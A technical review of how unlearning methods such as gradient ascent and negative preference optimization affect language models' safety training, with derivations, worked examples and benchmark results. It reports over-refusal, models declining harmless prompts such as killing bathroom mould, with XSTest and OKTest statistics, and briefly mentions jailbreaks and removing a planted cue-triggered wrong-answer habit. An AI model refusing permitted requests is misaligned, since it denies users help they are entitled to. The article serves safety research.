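# How different unlearning objectives damage safety training in language models

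## Unlearning, safety training and the ways one can harm the other

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or behaviour. Research on unlearning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is young but active. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers that have appeared since 2021. Most chatbots have also gone through safety training, a form of fine-tuning (later, shorter training on chosen examples) that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Unlearning usually changes the same weights (the model's internal numbers) that safety training changed, so an edit aimed at a handful of facts can alter how the model handles unrelated dangerous requests. The kind of harm depends partly on the update rule, which is the loss or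 the arithmetic on weights that a method uses to produce forgetting.

The oldest reason for unlearning is privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, and a model may have memorized such data. Another reason is copyright. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A third reason is hazardous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want models to lose knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. They regard refusals as the main existing safeguard, but an unreliable one, because attackers can get around them with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training).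 A model without the knowledge can reveal little even when a jailbreak works.

Some researchers go further and use unlearning as extra safety training. They collect harmful answers and train the model to forget how to give them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods in *The gains do not make up for the losses*. The purpose of unlearning affects how closely the material to be forgotten is related to the requests the model refuses. Harmful answers are responses to exactly those requests, while a novelist's biography has little to do with them.

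### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever part of the answer exists so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability:

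$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, which matters when a method increases it.

A model trained only on web text has learned to continue text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Even a model with some training as an assistant may lack this tendency. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's report that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully and that later versions had to be trained to refuse them.

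Safety training usually has two stages. In the supervised stage, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then train the model to lower its prediction loss on those pairs. In the preference stage, they take two answers to the same prompt, record which is better, and train the model to favour answers like it. Some models get only the first stage. Of the three that Zhao and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2-Chat-7B had gone through both stages, while Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B had only supervised training.

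On this account, a refusal is text that has become likely after certain prompts. The opening words "I can't help with that" have a high probability after a request for a poison and a very low one after a request for a pancake recipe. Some developers also put separate filters around the model, but the model's refusals come from the same weights as everything else it writes.

### From retraining to approximate updates

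The clean way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. In *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) judge this too costly to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. If two people ask for erasure 31 days apart, for example, the developer cannot handle both requests in a single run, because the GDPR allows 30 days for each. Qiu and colleagues note that companies also keep their training data private, so outside auditors cannot build the retrained model to compare it with the unlearned one. For large systems, this ideal model is therefore rarely available.

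Practical methods start from the finished model and adjust it. One notation will serve for all of them. The model undergoing the change is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before unlearning. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set, $D_r$, holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. In theory $D_r$ is all the rest of the training data; in practice it is a sample, or some other text that stands in for it. Most methods then minimize a total loss of the form

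$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda\, L_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $L_f$ goes down as the model forgets $D_f$. The retain loss $L_r$, also called the retain term, goes up when behaviour on $D_r$ gets worse or drifts, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Ren and colleagues describe two common choices for the retain term. One is the ordinary prediction loss on $D_r$. The other is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), which compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of the reference model at every position:

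$$L_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the two models agree and grows as they come apart.

The main update rules differ mostly in how they make the model forget. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the prediction loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also raises it, but its updates weaken as the loss rises. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a replacement answer. In task-vector subtraction, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model, which requires no forget loss of this kind.

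A retain term directly protects only what the developer put into $D_r$. Zhao and colleagues used 1,400 harmful examples as the forget set and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, as the retain set. Training on a retain set like that does little to directly preserve the model's refusals of dangerous requests, or to prevent it from refusing more than before. Whether the refusals survive then depends on how far the effects of the update spread.

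### Lost refusals, false refusals and broken output

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot forget a private individual's life story. If the chatbot declined to help a user forge a prescription before the change but offers advice afterwards, that is a lost refusal.

A false refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model declines a harmless request. For example, a user asks how to kill bathroom mould, and the chatbot, which used to recommend a cleaning product, replies that it cannot assist with killing. A model can also produce broken output, such as the word "flour" forty times or an empty line when the user asks for a pancake recipe. Researchers call it collapse when a model stops producing coherent text, and it may affect every prompt or only one kind. Collapse on only one kind of prompt is easy to miss. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearned models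 gave incomplete or gibberish replies to questions the original model could answer, and finds that standard fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to revealing these failures.

An update that makes refusals more likely across the board will reduce lost refusals but add false ones. There is some reason to expect the two to change together. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had two chat models classify sentences as safe or unsafe and estimated how much single words contributed to the classification. The word "kill" carried similar weight in a question about killing a person and in one about killing a Python process (stopping a program). Classifying a sentence differs somewhat from deciding whether to answer it, so the experiment is indirect evidence about refusals. But insofar as refusals depend on alarming words more than on meaning, a single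 update will affect how the model responds to both kinds of prompt.

Unlearning can make a model look safer by breaking its output, because gibberish is harmless. For example, a model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts and answer the other 10. After unlearning, it might refuse 30, answer 5 and write nonsense for the other 65. The share of harmful answers has halved, but the model has lost two thirds of its refusals. A developer who measured only harmful answers would report an improvement. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for this reason, because they accepted blank space or irrelevant text as a proper response to a harmful prompt.

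A model that responds with nonsense when asked for a weapon recipe does keep that recipe hidden. *SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark on hazardous science, separates replies that are harmless because the model refuses from replies that are harmless because it does not know the answer. The distinction matters when the user moves to another topic, because a model that has lost its refusals will try to answer the next dangerous question too, and it may well know the answer to that one.

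Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning can also weaken safety indirectly. Removing dual-use knowledge, which has both good and bad applications, can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws in detail may fail to recognize and avoid similar flaws elsewhere. They do not measure this effect, but if they are right, even removing exactly the targeted knowledge could make a model somewhat less safe.

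### What the usual tests measure

Two figures describe a model's behaviour on harmful prompts. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines, and the share of harmful answers is the share it answers with harmful content. The two need not add up to 100%, as the example of the 100 prompts shows. The refusal rate also depends on how a study identifies refusals. Zhao and colleagues use an automatic classifier and count only direct denials. They take plain harmful prompts from four datasets. They also test ten jailbreak methods, for which they report the share of attacks that succeed.

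A model should rarely refuse harmless prompts, and two test sets measure how often it does. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as questions about killing weeds or stealing a car in a video game, that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand to resemble unsafe ones. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, most of which differ by only a few words. These are included because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts. Annotators label each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, the last covering replies that object and then answer anyway. OKTest, from Shi and colleagues, has 300 safe questions built around a list of sensitive words. GPT-4 drafted the questions and people checked them.

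Models differ widely on these tests even before unlearning. In the XSTest results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) cut full refusals to 14% without changing the weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe prompts. A false-refusal rate for an unlearned model is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the reference model under the same system prompt.

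Researchers often measure general ability with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and MT-Bench, which sets open-ended tasks over more than one turn and uses another language model to grade the replies. A drop in MMLU score can reveal over-forgetting, in which a model still writes fluently but has lost knowledge beyond the forget set. But evaluators commonly score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so a model that writes badly may still score respectably. MT-Bench is better at detecting bad writing because it grades replies the model has written.

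Tests of forgetting vary with the purpose of unlearning, and *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) represents the privacy case. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, fine-tuned models on all of them, and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, the researchers could use little compute to train a comparison model that had never been trained on the ones to be forgotten. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's probabilities for true and false answers match those of the comparison model. Model utility combines scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

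MUSE tests the unlearning of copyrighted text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Its six criteria cover word-for-word recall, factual recall, traces that reveal the text was used in training, performance on the retain set, and how well a method works on large requests and on repeated ones. WMDP consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues chose questions near hazardous knowledge and left out the most sensitive material so they could publish the test. A good method lowers the WMDP score and leaves MMLU and MT-Bench scores roughly unchanged.

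In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning experiments, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) name TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. The framework's metrics cover memorization, privacy and utility, but none tests refusals. A sharp rise in false refusals might affect the scores indirectly, if the model began declining ordinary questions about authors, but the resulting score would look the same as forgetting. A model could lose all its refusals and keep its scores on all three benchmarks, because TOFU and MUSE contain no harmful requests and WMDP, despite its dangerous subject matter, only has the model choose among four options.

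## Gradient ascent and why it makes models collapse

Gradient ascent, which raises the prediction loss on the forget set, is the simplest of the update rules. Written as a quantity to minimize, its forget loss is the average log-probability of the answers in that set:

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In a single step, the software runs a batch of forget examples through the model and records the probability of every answer token. From these it computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise $L_f$ fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

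$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the move.

Gradient ascent needs only examples of what the model should stop producing. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used it to make models forget harmful answers. They point out that harmful examples are cheap to collect from user reports, while good answers often require paid writers. Because the model has no good answers to learn from, they expect only that it will stop giving harmful ones, and they accept that it may write nonsense instead.

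The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) rejects another argument from supporters, that ascent roughly undoes training by reversing the direction of its steps. Each step of the original training depended on the steps before it, so the effect of one group of examples is mixed into everything the model learned later. Ascent starts from the finished model and moves it to a new state instead of returning it to an earlier one.

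### A push that does not fade

At each position in the text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, then

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $y$ is the token to forget. Differentiating the second expression gives

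$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

A step of gradient ascent applied directly to the logits would lower the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raise every other logit by $\eta p_j$. Ordinary training reverses these signs, so it raises the target's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, which shrinks to zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, and training slows down. Under ascent, $1-p_y$ grows towards 1 as $p_y$ falls towards zero, so the push is strongest when the model already assigns the token almost no probability.

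In this example, a model has memorized that an invented author was born in Lima, and it can choose among three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The table shows gradient ascent on "Lima" with a learning rate of 1. This is far higher than in practice but keeps the example short.

| Steps taken | Logits (Lima, Cairo, Oslo) | Lima | Cairo | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
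| 1 | 1.67, 1.24, 0.09 | 53.7% | 35.2% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 1.20, 1.60, 0.20 | 35.1% | 52.1% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.55, 2.12, 0.33 | 15.2% | 72.7% | 12.2% |
| 4 | −0.30, 2.84, 0.45 | 3.8% | 88.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | −2.25, 4.68, 0.57 | 0.1% | 98.3% | 1.6% |
| 8 | −4.25, 6.66, 0.59 | 0.002% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The first step lowers Lima's logit by 0.33. The eighth lowers it by 1.00, even though Lima's probability has already fallen to about 0.01%. From about the sixth step on, each step adds roughly 2 to the prediction loss, and nothing in the formula stops the increase.

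Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem by writing the gradient another way:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_y = \frac{1}{p_y}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

Wang and colleagues call the factor $1/p_y$ the inverse confidence. It is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 for a token with a probability of 0.001. For the target's own logit, $\nabla p_y$ equals $p_y(1-p_y)$, so the full gradient has size $1-p_y$, which approaches 1 as $p_y$ falls. The token at 0.001 therefore gets about twice the gradient of the token at 0.5, though it has almost no probability left to remove. In a long answer, tokens that the model has already forgotten account for a disproportionate share of the update, and any harm they do to other text continues at full strength. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying each token's term by a power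 of its probability, which cancels some or all of the extra weight. The damage to other data became much smaller relative to the amount of forgetting.

### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so any probability Lima loses must go to other tokens. In the example, nearly all of it goes to Cairo, which started in second place. Oslo gains a little at first but ends below its starting point. This happens because each step raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, which widens any lead.

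The concentration is worse when the target is already unlikely. Starting again from logits 2, 1 and 0, one step of ascent on Oslo cuts its probability from 9.0% to 2.2%. Lima rises from 66.5% to 78.8%, and Cairo falls from 24.5% to 19.0% even though it wasn't the target. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls this the squeezing effect and extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences, where pushing down unlikely sequences concentrates probability on the most likely one.

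The gradient ascent loss doesn't specify a replacement answer. It rewards any change that makes the old answer less likely, and as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes, this can happen by lowering the target's logit or by raising the others. The model's new answer therefore depends largely on which other answers were already likely. It could be another city or a reworded version of the forgotten fact. Shankar and colleagues describe such rewording as a common way for supposedly removed knowledge to remain accessible.

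In a model with safety training, the most likely alternative to a harmful answer is often a refusal. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on harmful answers, using a forget set that contained no refusals. Before ascent, LLaMA-2-Chat answered a request to outline how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency with a numbered list of steps. Afterwards it refused and explained why. Its refusal rate on the forget-set prompts rose from 67% to 96%. For Vicuna, which comes from the same base model but had no preference training, the rate rose only from 32% to 47% with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The two models differ in other ways too, but this is the result one would expect if ascent mostly strengthens a behavior the model already has. Ascent also leads to refusals of harmless requests.

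Developers can add a replacement answer to the loss. Yao and colleagues used a "mismatch" term, which trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with random answers taken from unrelated questions. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, adding this term to gradient ascent raised the share of distinct words in replies to harmful prompts from 0.12 to 0.83. On Llama 2, it lowered the share from 0.95 to 0.24, so the term does not reliably make replies more varied.

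### How a whole model collapses

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so gradient ascent updates that never shrink keep changing weights the model needs for everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves how fast the weights move in a two-class logistic regression. If the forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another and no more numerous than the model's dimensions, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. With NPO, the method the paper proposes, that distance grows only logarithmically. The theorem covers a much simpler model than a chatbot. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Shankar and colleagues cite proofs by Garg and colleagues that ascent drives values inside the network towards infinity and makes the weights grow without limit.

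Zhang and colleagues then showed the collapse in Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. TOFU's forget quality score is the p-value from a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the authors. Zhang and colleagues count a score above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. With ten or twenty authors, it rose for a while without reaching 0.05, then dropped to a tiny fraction of its peak. Model utility also fell quickly, in some runs to zero, and the model began to write gibberish.

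Forget quality falls as the model keeps forgetting because ascent overshoots the ideal, which is a model never trained on text about the author. That model would still give Lima some probability, say 10%, as a plausible birthplace. In the three-token example, ascent passes 10% between the third and fourth steps and keeps lowering the probability, so the model briefly resembles the ideal and then moves further from it.

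In a similar experiment with ten TOFU authors and about 60 steps, Wang and colleagues compared the direction of each update with the direction that would raise the loss on other data. The harm to data the model was meant to keep was about as large as the effect on the forget set. Most of this harm came between steps 20 and 40, after which the damage per step shrank. It was also much greater in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge, than in the middle and late ones. This may help explain why collapse affects a model's basic ability to write as well as the facts near the target.

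Shankar and colleagues report a test on OPT-2.7B with Harry Potter text in which perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached about $10^{71}$. A model that guessed blindly among 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. After enough gradient ascent, a model can do far worse than blind guessing because it is confident in wrong predictions.

### Learning rates, stopping times and remaining uses

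One way to keep gradient ascent from going too far is to stop it early. Wang and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent can do more good than harm when the extent of unlearning is well controlled. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes it as often effective on small forget sets over a few epochs (passes through the data). But it is hard to know when to stop, because Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied greatly between tasks and followed no pattern they could identify.

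The loss on harmful answers is a poor guide to whether a model has stopped giving them. In an early experiment with OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues saw this loss rise to about 60 after some 200 batches, while the model was still insulting people on request. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then the model was producing nothing but whitespace. This is probably because the loss measures only the exact answers in the forget set, and the model can still give other harmful answers to the same questions. Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. On a model without a strong tendency to refuse, following that advice produces broken text.

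Zhao and colleagues instead ended training when the model could no longer give meaningful replies to a separate set of prompts. This took 200 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ for LLaMA-2-Chat and 500 steps at $5\times10^{-5}$ for Mistral. These rates are much higher than the $10^{-5}$ that Zhang and colleagues used, but the figures are not directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues trained only small added matrices and left the original weights fixed.

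Work from 2026 mostly uses gradient ascent under tight constraints. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes it among the methods for removing a planted habit of picking a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a cue appears. The forget set has 500 examples, the learning rate starts at $5\times10^{-6}$ and declines steadily, and the retain term has a weight of 5. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size on the forget set than on the retain set. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one procedure runs ascent for only two epochs and then repairs the model with ordinary training on the retain set.

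There is also an argument for continuing to push a model to forget. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 other unlearning methods and found that further training on only 20 forgotten examples brought back much of the rest. They argue that many of these methods stop pushing too soon. Gradient ascent keeps pushing, but they use it only as a counterexample because the model's general abilities collapse within tens of steps. Their own method also keeps pushing, but it sets a target level and pushes less once the model is well past it.

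Better control of the step size may not be enough, however. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that ascent often fails because the forget set and the retain set are statistically related. If a developer picks the forget set at random from the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on those examples as on any new ones. Pushing performance on them below that level also lowers performance on new examples. The paper gives a toy case in which ascent leaves the model in a poor solution that later fine-tuning cannot escape, so procedures that rely on repairing the model afterwards may fail. The argument is strongest for random forget sets. Harmful answers differ more from the rest of the data, so a developer may be able to separate them.

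### Collapse on one kind of prompt

Gradient ascent combined with a penalty that preserves ordinary answers can make a model collapse on harmful prompts while it still works on others. When Yao and colleagues ran ascent alone for about 1,000 batches, the model broke down on ordinary questions too. Asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the word "Answer". They then added a KL penalty on ordinary questions. On OPT-1.3B, the share of harmful replies to harmful prompts fell from 47% to 1%, and more than 80% of the text in its replies to harmful prompts was a single repeated character. On ordinary questions, the score from an automatic grader barely moved, from −3.60 to −3.84.

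An approximation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) helps explain how this can happen. It estimates how much an update on one token changes the probability of another by multiplying two similarities, one between the prediction errors at the two positions and one between the model's internal states there. If harmful requests put the model in similar internal states, an update on some of them also changes its replies to the rest. This fits the results of Yao and colleagues, in which harmful prompts outside the forget set also got broken replies. Questions about geography put the model in different internal states, so the update should affect them less, and the KL penalty corrects much of the remaining damage.

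A model can learn to tell the forget set from the retain set by format or wording rather than meaning. Yao and colleagues warn that if the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is, say, book text, the model can learn to break down on anything that looks like a question. Harmless questions with alarming words are at risk for a similar reason, because they resemble the forget set and a retain set of general questions contains few such questions.

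Average scores can easily miss this kind of collapse, because the test set may contain no prompts like the affected ones and multiple-choice questions require no writing. After Zhao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to LLaMA-2-Chat, its average on the general benchmarks, which are largely multiple choice, fell from 51.3 to 47.9, while its score on the written tasks of MT-Bench fell from 4.96 to 2.65 out of 10. They attribute the drop mainly to the model starting to refuse requests or criticize their wording, so this is not an example of gibberish, but it shows that a model's writing can change a lot while its average score changes fairly little.

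Automatic classifiers can miss a collapse even on the affected prompts. Yao and colleagues measured harm with a moderation model that counts a row of spaces as harmless, so the 1% figure on OPT-1.3B does not show that the model has stopped working. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier with six labels. Five cover acceptable replies, including refusing, correcting a false assumption and admitting ignorance, and all five count towards the refusal rate. The sixth covers replies that follow the harmful instruction. No label covers broken text, so a blank reply might count as a refusal, and a garbled one that begins with "Step 1" might count as compliance. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by stopping before the output broke down and by excluding blank and irrelevant replies.

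Simple checks on the text catch only some bad replies. For example, a low share of distinct words reveals a reply that repeats one character, but not a string of random words, which hardly repeats.

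## Negative preference optimization and the limits of its brake

Like gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but it multiplies each answer's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent causes. How much the weight slows the damage depends on a setting called β, the length of the answers and the training data. In several recent tests, NPO has still badly damaged models' writing.

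### From DPO to NPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a prompt $x$ with two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

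where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting that controls how sharply the loss responds to changes from the reference model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference model, or when the rejected answer loses it.

A forget set supplies rejected answers but no preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore deleted the $y_w$ term and doubled the factor in front. With $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one, the result is

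$$L_f(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big]$$

Because $r^\beta$ is positive, this loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss can fall forever. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $\log r$ is just the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

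The last factor is the gradient of gradient ascent. The fraction in front is the brake.

Before the first step the two models are identical, so $r = 1$ and the weight is $2/(1+1) = 1$. NPO's first step is therefore a step of gradient ascent. As $r$ falls towards zero, the weight does too. If an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, the weight rises above 1, towards a limit of 2, and NPO pushes the answer down harder than gradient ascent would.

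As β goes to zero, $r^\beta$ goes to 1 for every positive $r$, so the weight goes to 1 everywhere and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. The same result follows from the loss, which for small β is approximately $(2/\beta)\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is a constant, and the second differs from the gradient ascent loss only by the reference model's fixed log-probability.

### How fast the push fades

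When an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, NPO's weight on the gradient is about 0.18 with β = 1 but 0.89 with β = 0.1. At a hundredth of the original probability, the weights are 0.02 and 0.77. With a small β, NPO therefore keeps pushing down the probability of a short answer almost as strongly as gradient ascent would, long after the model has stopped giving that answer.

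The three-city example shows how the brake works. The model again starts with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for Lima, Cairo and Oslo and must forget Lima. The learning rate and β are both 1.

| Steps taken | Lima under gradient ascent | Lima under NPO | NPO weight for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 53.7% | 53.7% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.0% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 12.3% | 0.31 |
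| 6 | 0.1% | 5.7% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.002% | 3.6% | 0.10 |

The eighth step of NPO lowers Lima's logit by 0.12, compared with 1.00 for gradient ascent. If a model that had never seen the fact would give Lima a probability of 10%, both methods push the probability below that level, but NPO keeps it close to 10% for several steps, so the stopping time doesn't have to be chosen as precisely.

The slowdown explains Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which compares linear with logarithmic growth in the distance from the starting weights. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers an answer's log-probability by a fixed amount $c$ per step, and let $u = -\log r$ be the total drop. Under gradient ascent, $u = ct$ after $t$ steps. Under NPO, $u$ grows by $c$ times the weight at each step. The weight is about $2e^{-\beta u}$ once $r^\beta$ is small, so $u$ grows roughly as $(1/\beta)\log t$. With β = 1, doubling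 the number of steps then halves the answer's probability. With β = 0.1, doubling the steps divides it by about a thousand, so logarithmic growth can still be fast when β is small. Because a logarithm grows without limit, NPO keeps lowering the answer's probability, though ever more slowly.

The brake also doesn't control where the freed probability goes. In the example, Cairo ends with 89%. In a real model, the likeliest alternative is often the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* when they trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors. The original model wrote that one invented novelist typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and the new answer's word overlap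 with it from 1.00 to 0.20, so the automatic measures pointed to successful forgetting even though the new answer stated the same fact. NPO's answer was still far better English than the output of gradient ascent, which in the same experiment left a model that repeated the word "always".

### Long answers and single tokens

The ratio $r$ is a product over the answer's tokens, so small changes to each token's probability multiply into a very large change in $r$ when the answer is long. The table shows the weight when every token has half its original probability.

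| Tokens in the answer | Ratio $r$ | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 20 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| 100 | $8\times10^{-31}$ | 0.002 | practically 0 |

A token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45 may still be the model's first choice, but with β = 1, NPO has by then almost stopped pushing down the 20-token answer. This is one reason to use a small β with long answers. A small β barely restrains the push on short answers, however, so no single value suits a forget set whose answers differ greatly in length.

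A single token can also release or apply the brake for a whole answer. If "Lima" has dropped to a millionth of its original probability while the other 19 tokens in the sentence have not moved, the ratio for the sentence is a millionth, and every token in it gets the same tiny weight. Wang and colleagues, who wrote about the inverse confidence in gradient ascent, proposed a token-level variant called TNPO. It gives each token its own ratio $r_t$ and sums over the answer:

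$$L_f(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_t \log(1 + r_t^\beta)\right]$$

Each token now has the weight $2r_t^\beta/(1+r_t^\beta)$. If β = 1 and every token has half its original probability, the weight is 0.67 whether the answer has one token or a hundred. But even after "Lima" has become unlikely, TNPO keeps lowering the probabilities of "was" and "born" at nearly full strength for as long as those words stay likely.

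To compare such rules, Wang and colleagues use a quantity they call the G-effect, short for gradient effect. It measures how far an unlearning update helps or harms some other objective. If $R$ is the prediction loss on any chosen set of data, the G-effect is the dot product

$$G = \nabla_\theta R(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

An unlearning step of length η changes $R$ by about $-\eta G$, so a negative G-effect means the loss on the chosen data goes up. This is the aim on the forget set but damage on retained data. Wang and colleagues made the same kind of measurement when they compared update directions for gradient ascent.

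For one forget example, NPO's G-effect is gradient ascent's multiplied by the weight. The weight shrinks the forgetting and the damage in the same proportion, as a lower learning rate would. Any further advantage has to come from differences between examples. Suppose two forget examples each contribute −4 on the forget set, while on retained data the first contributes −1 and the second −4. Gradient ascent adds these up to −8 on the forget set and −5 on retained data. If NPO gives the first example a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.2, the totals are −4.8 and −1.8, which is much less damage relative to the forgetting. Swapping the weights gives −4.8 and −4.2, which is more damage relative to the forgetting than gradient ascent causes.

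Wang and colleagues found that NPO damages retained data less than gradient ascent does, but also forgets less strongly. Li and colleagues say NPO's weights tend to favour examples that do less harm to retained data, but they call this weighting error-prone. They also cite evidence that weighting gradient ascent token by token works better than NPO's single weight per answer. This is consistent with how a single weight is calculated over a long answer, and TNPO is based on the same reasoning.

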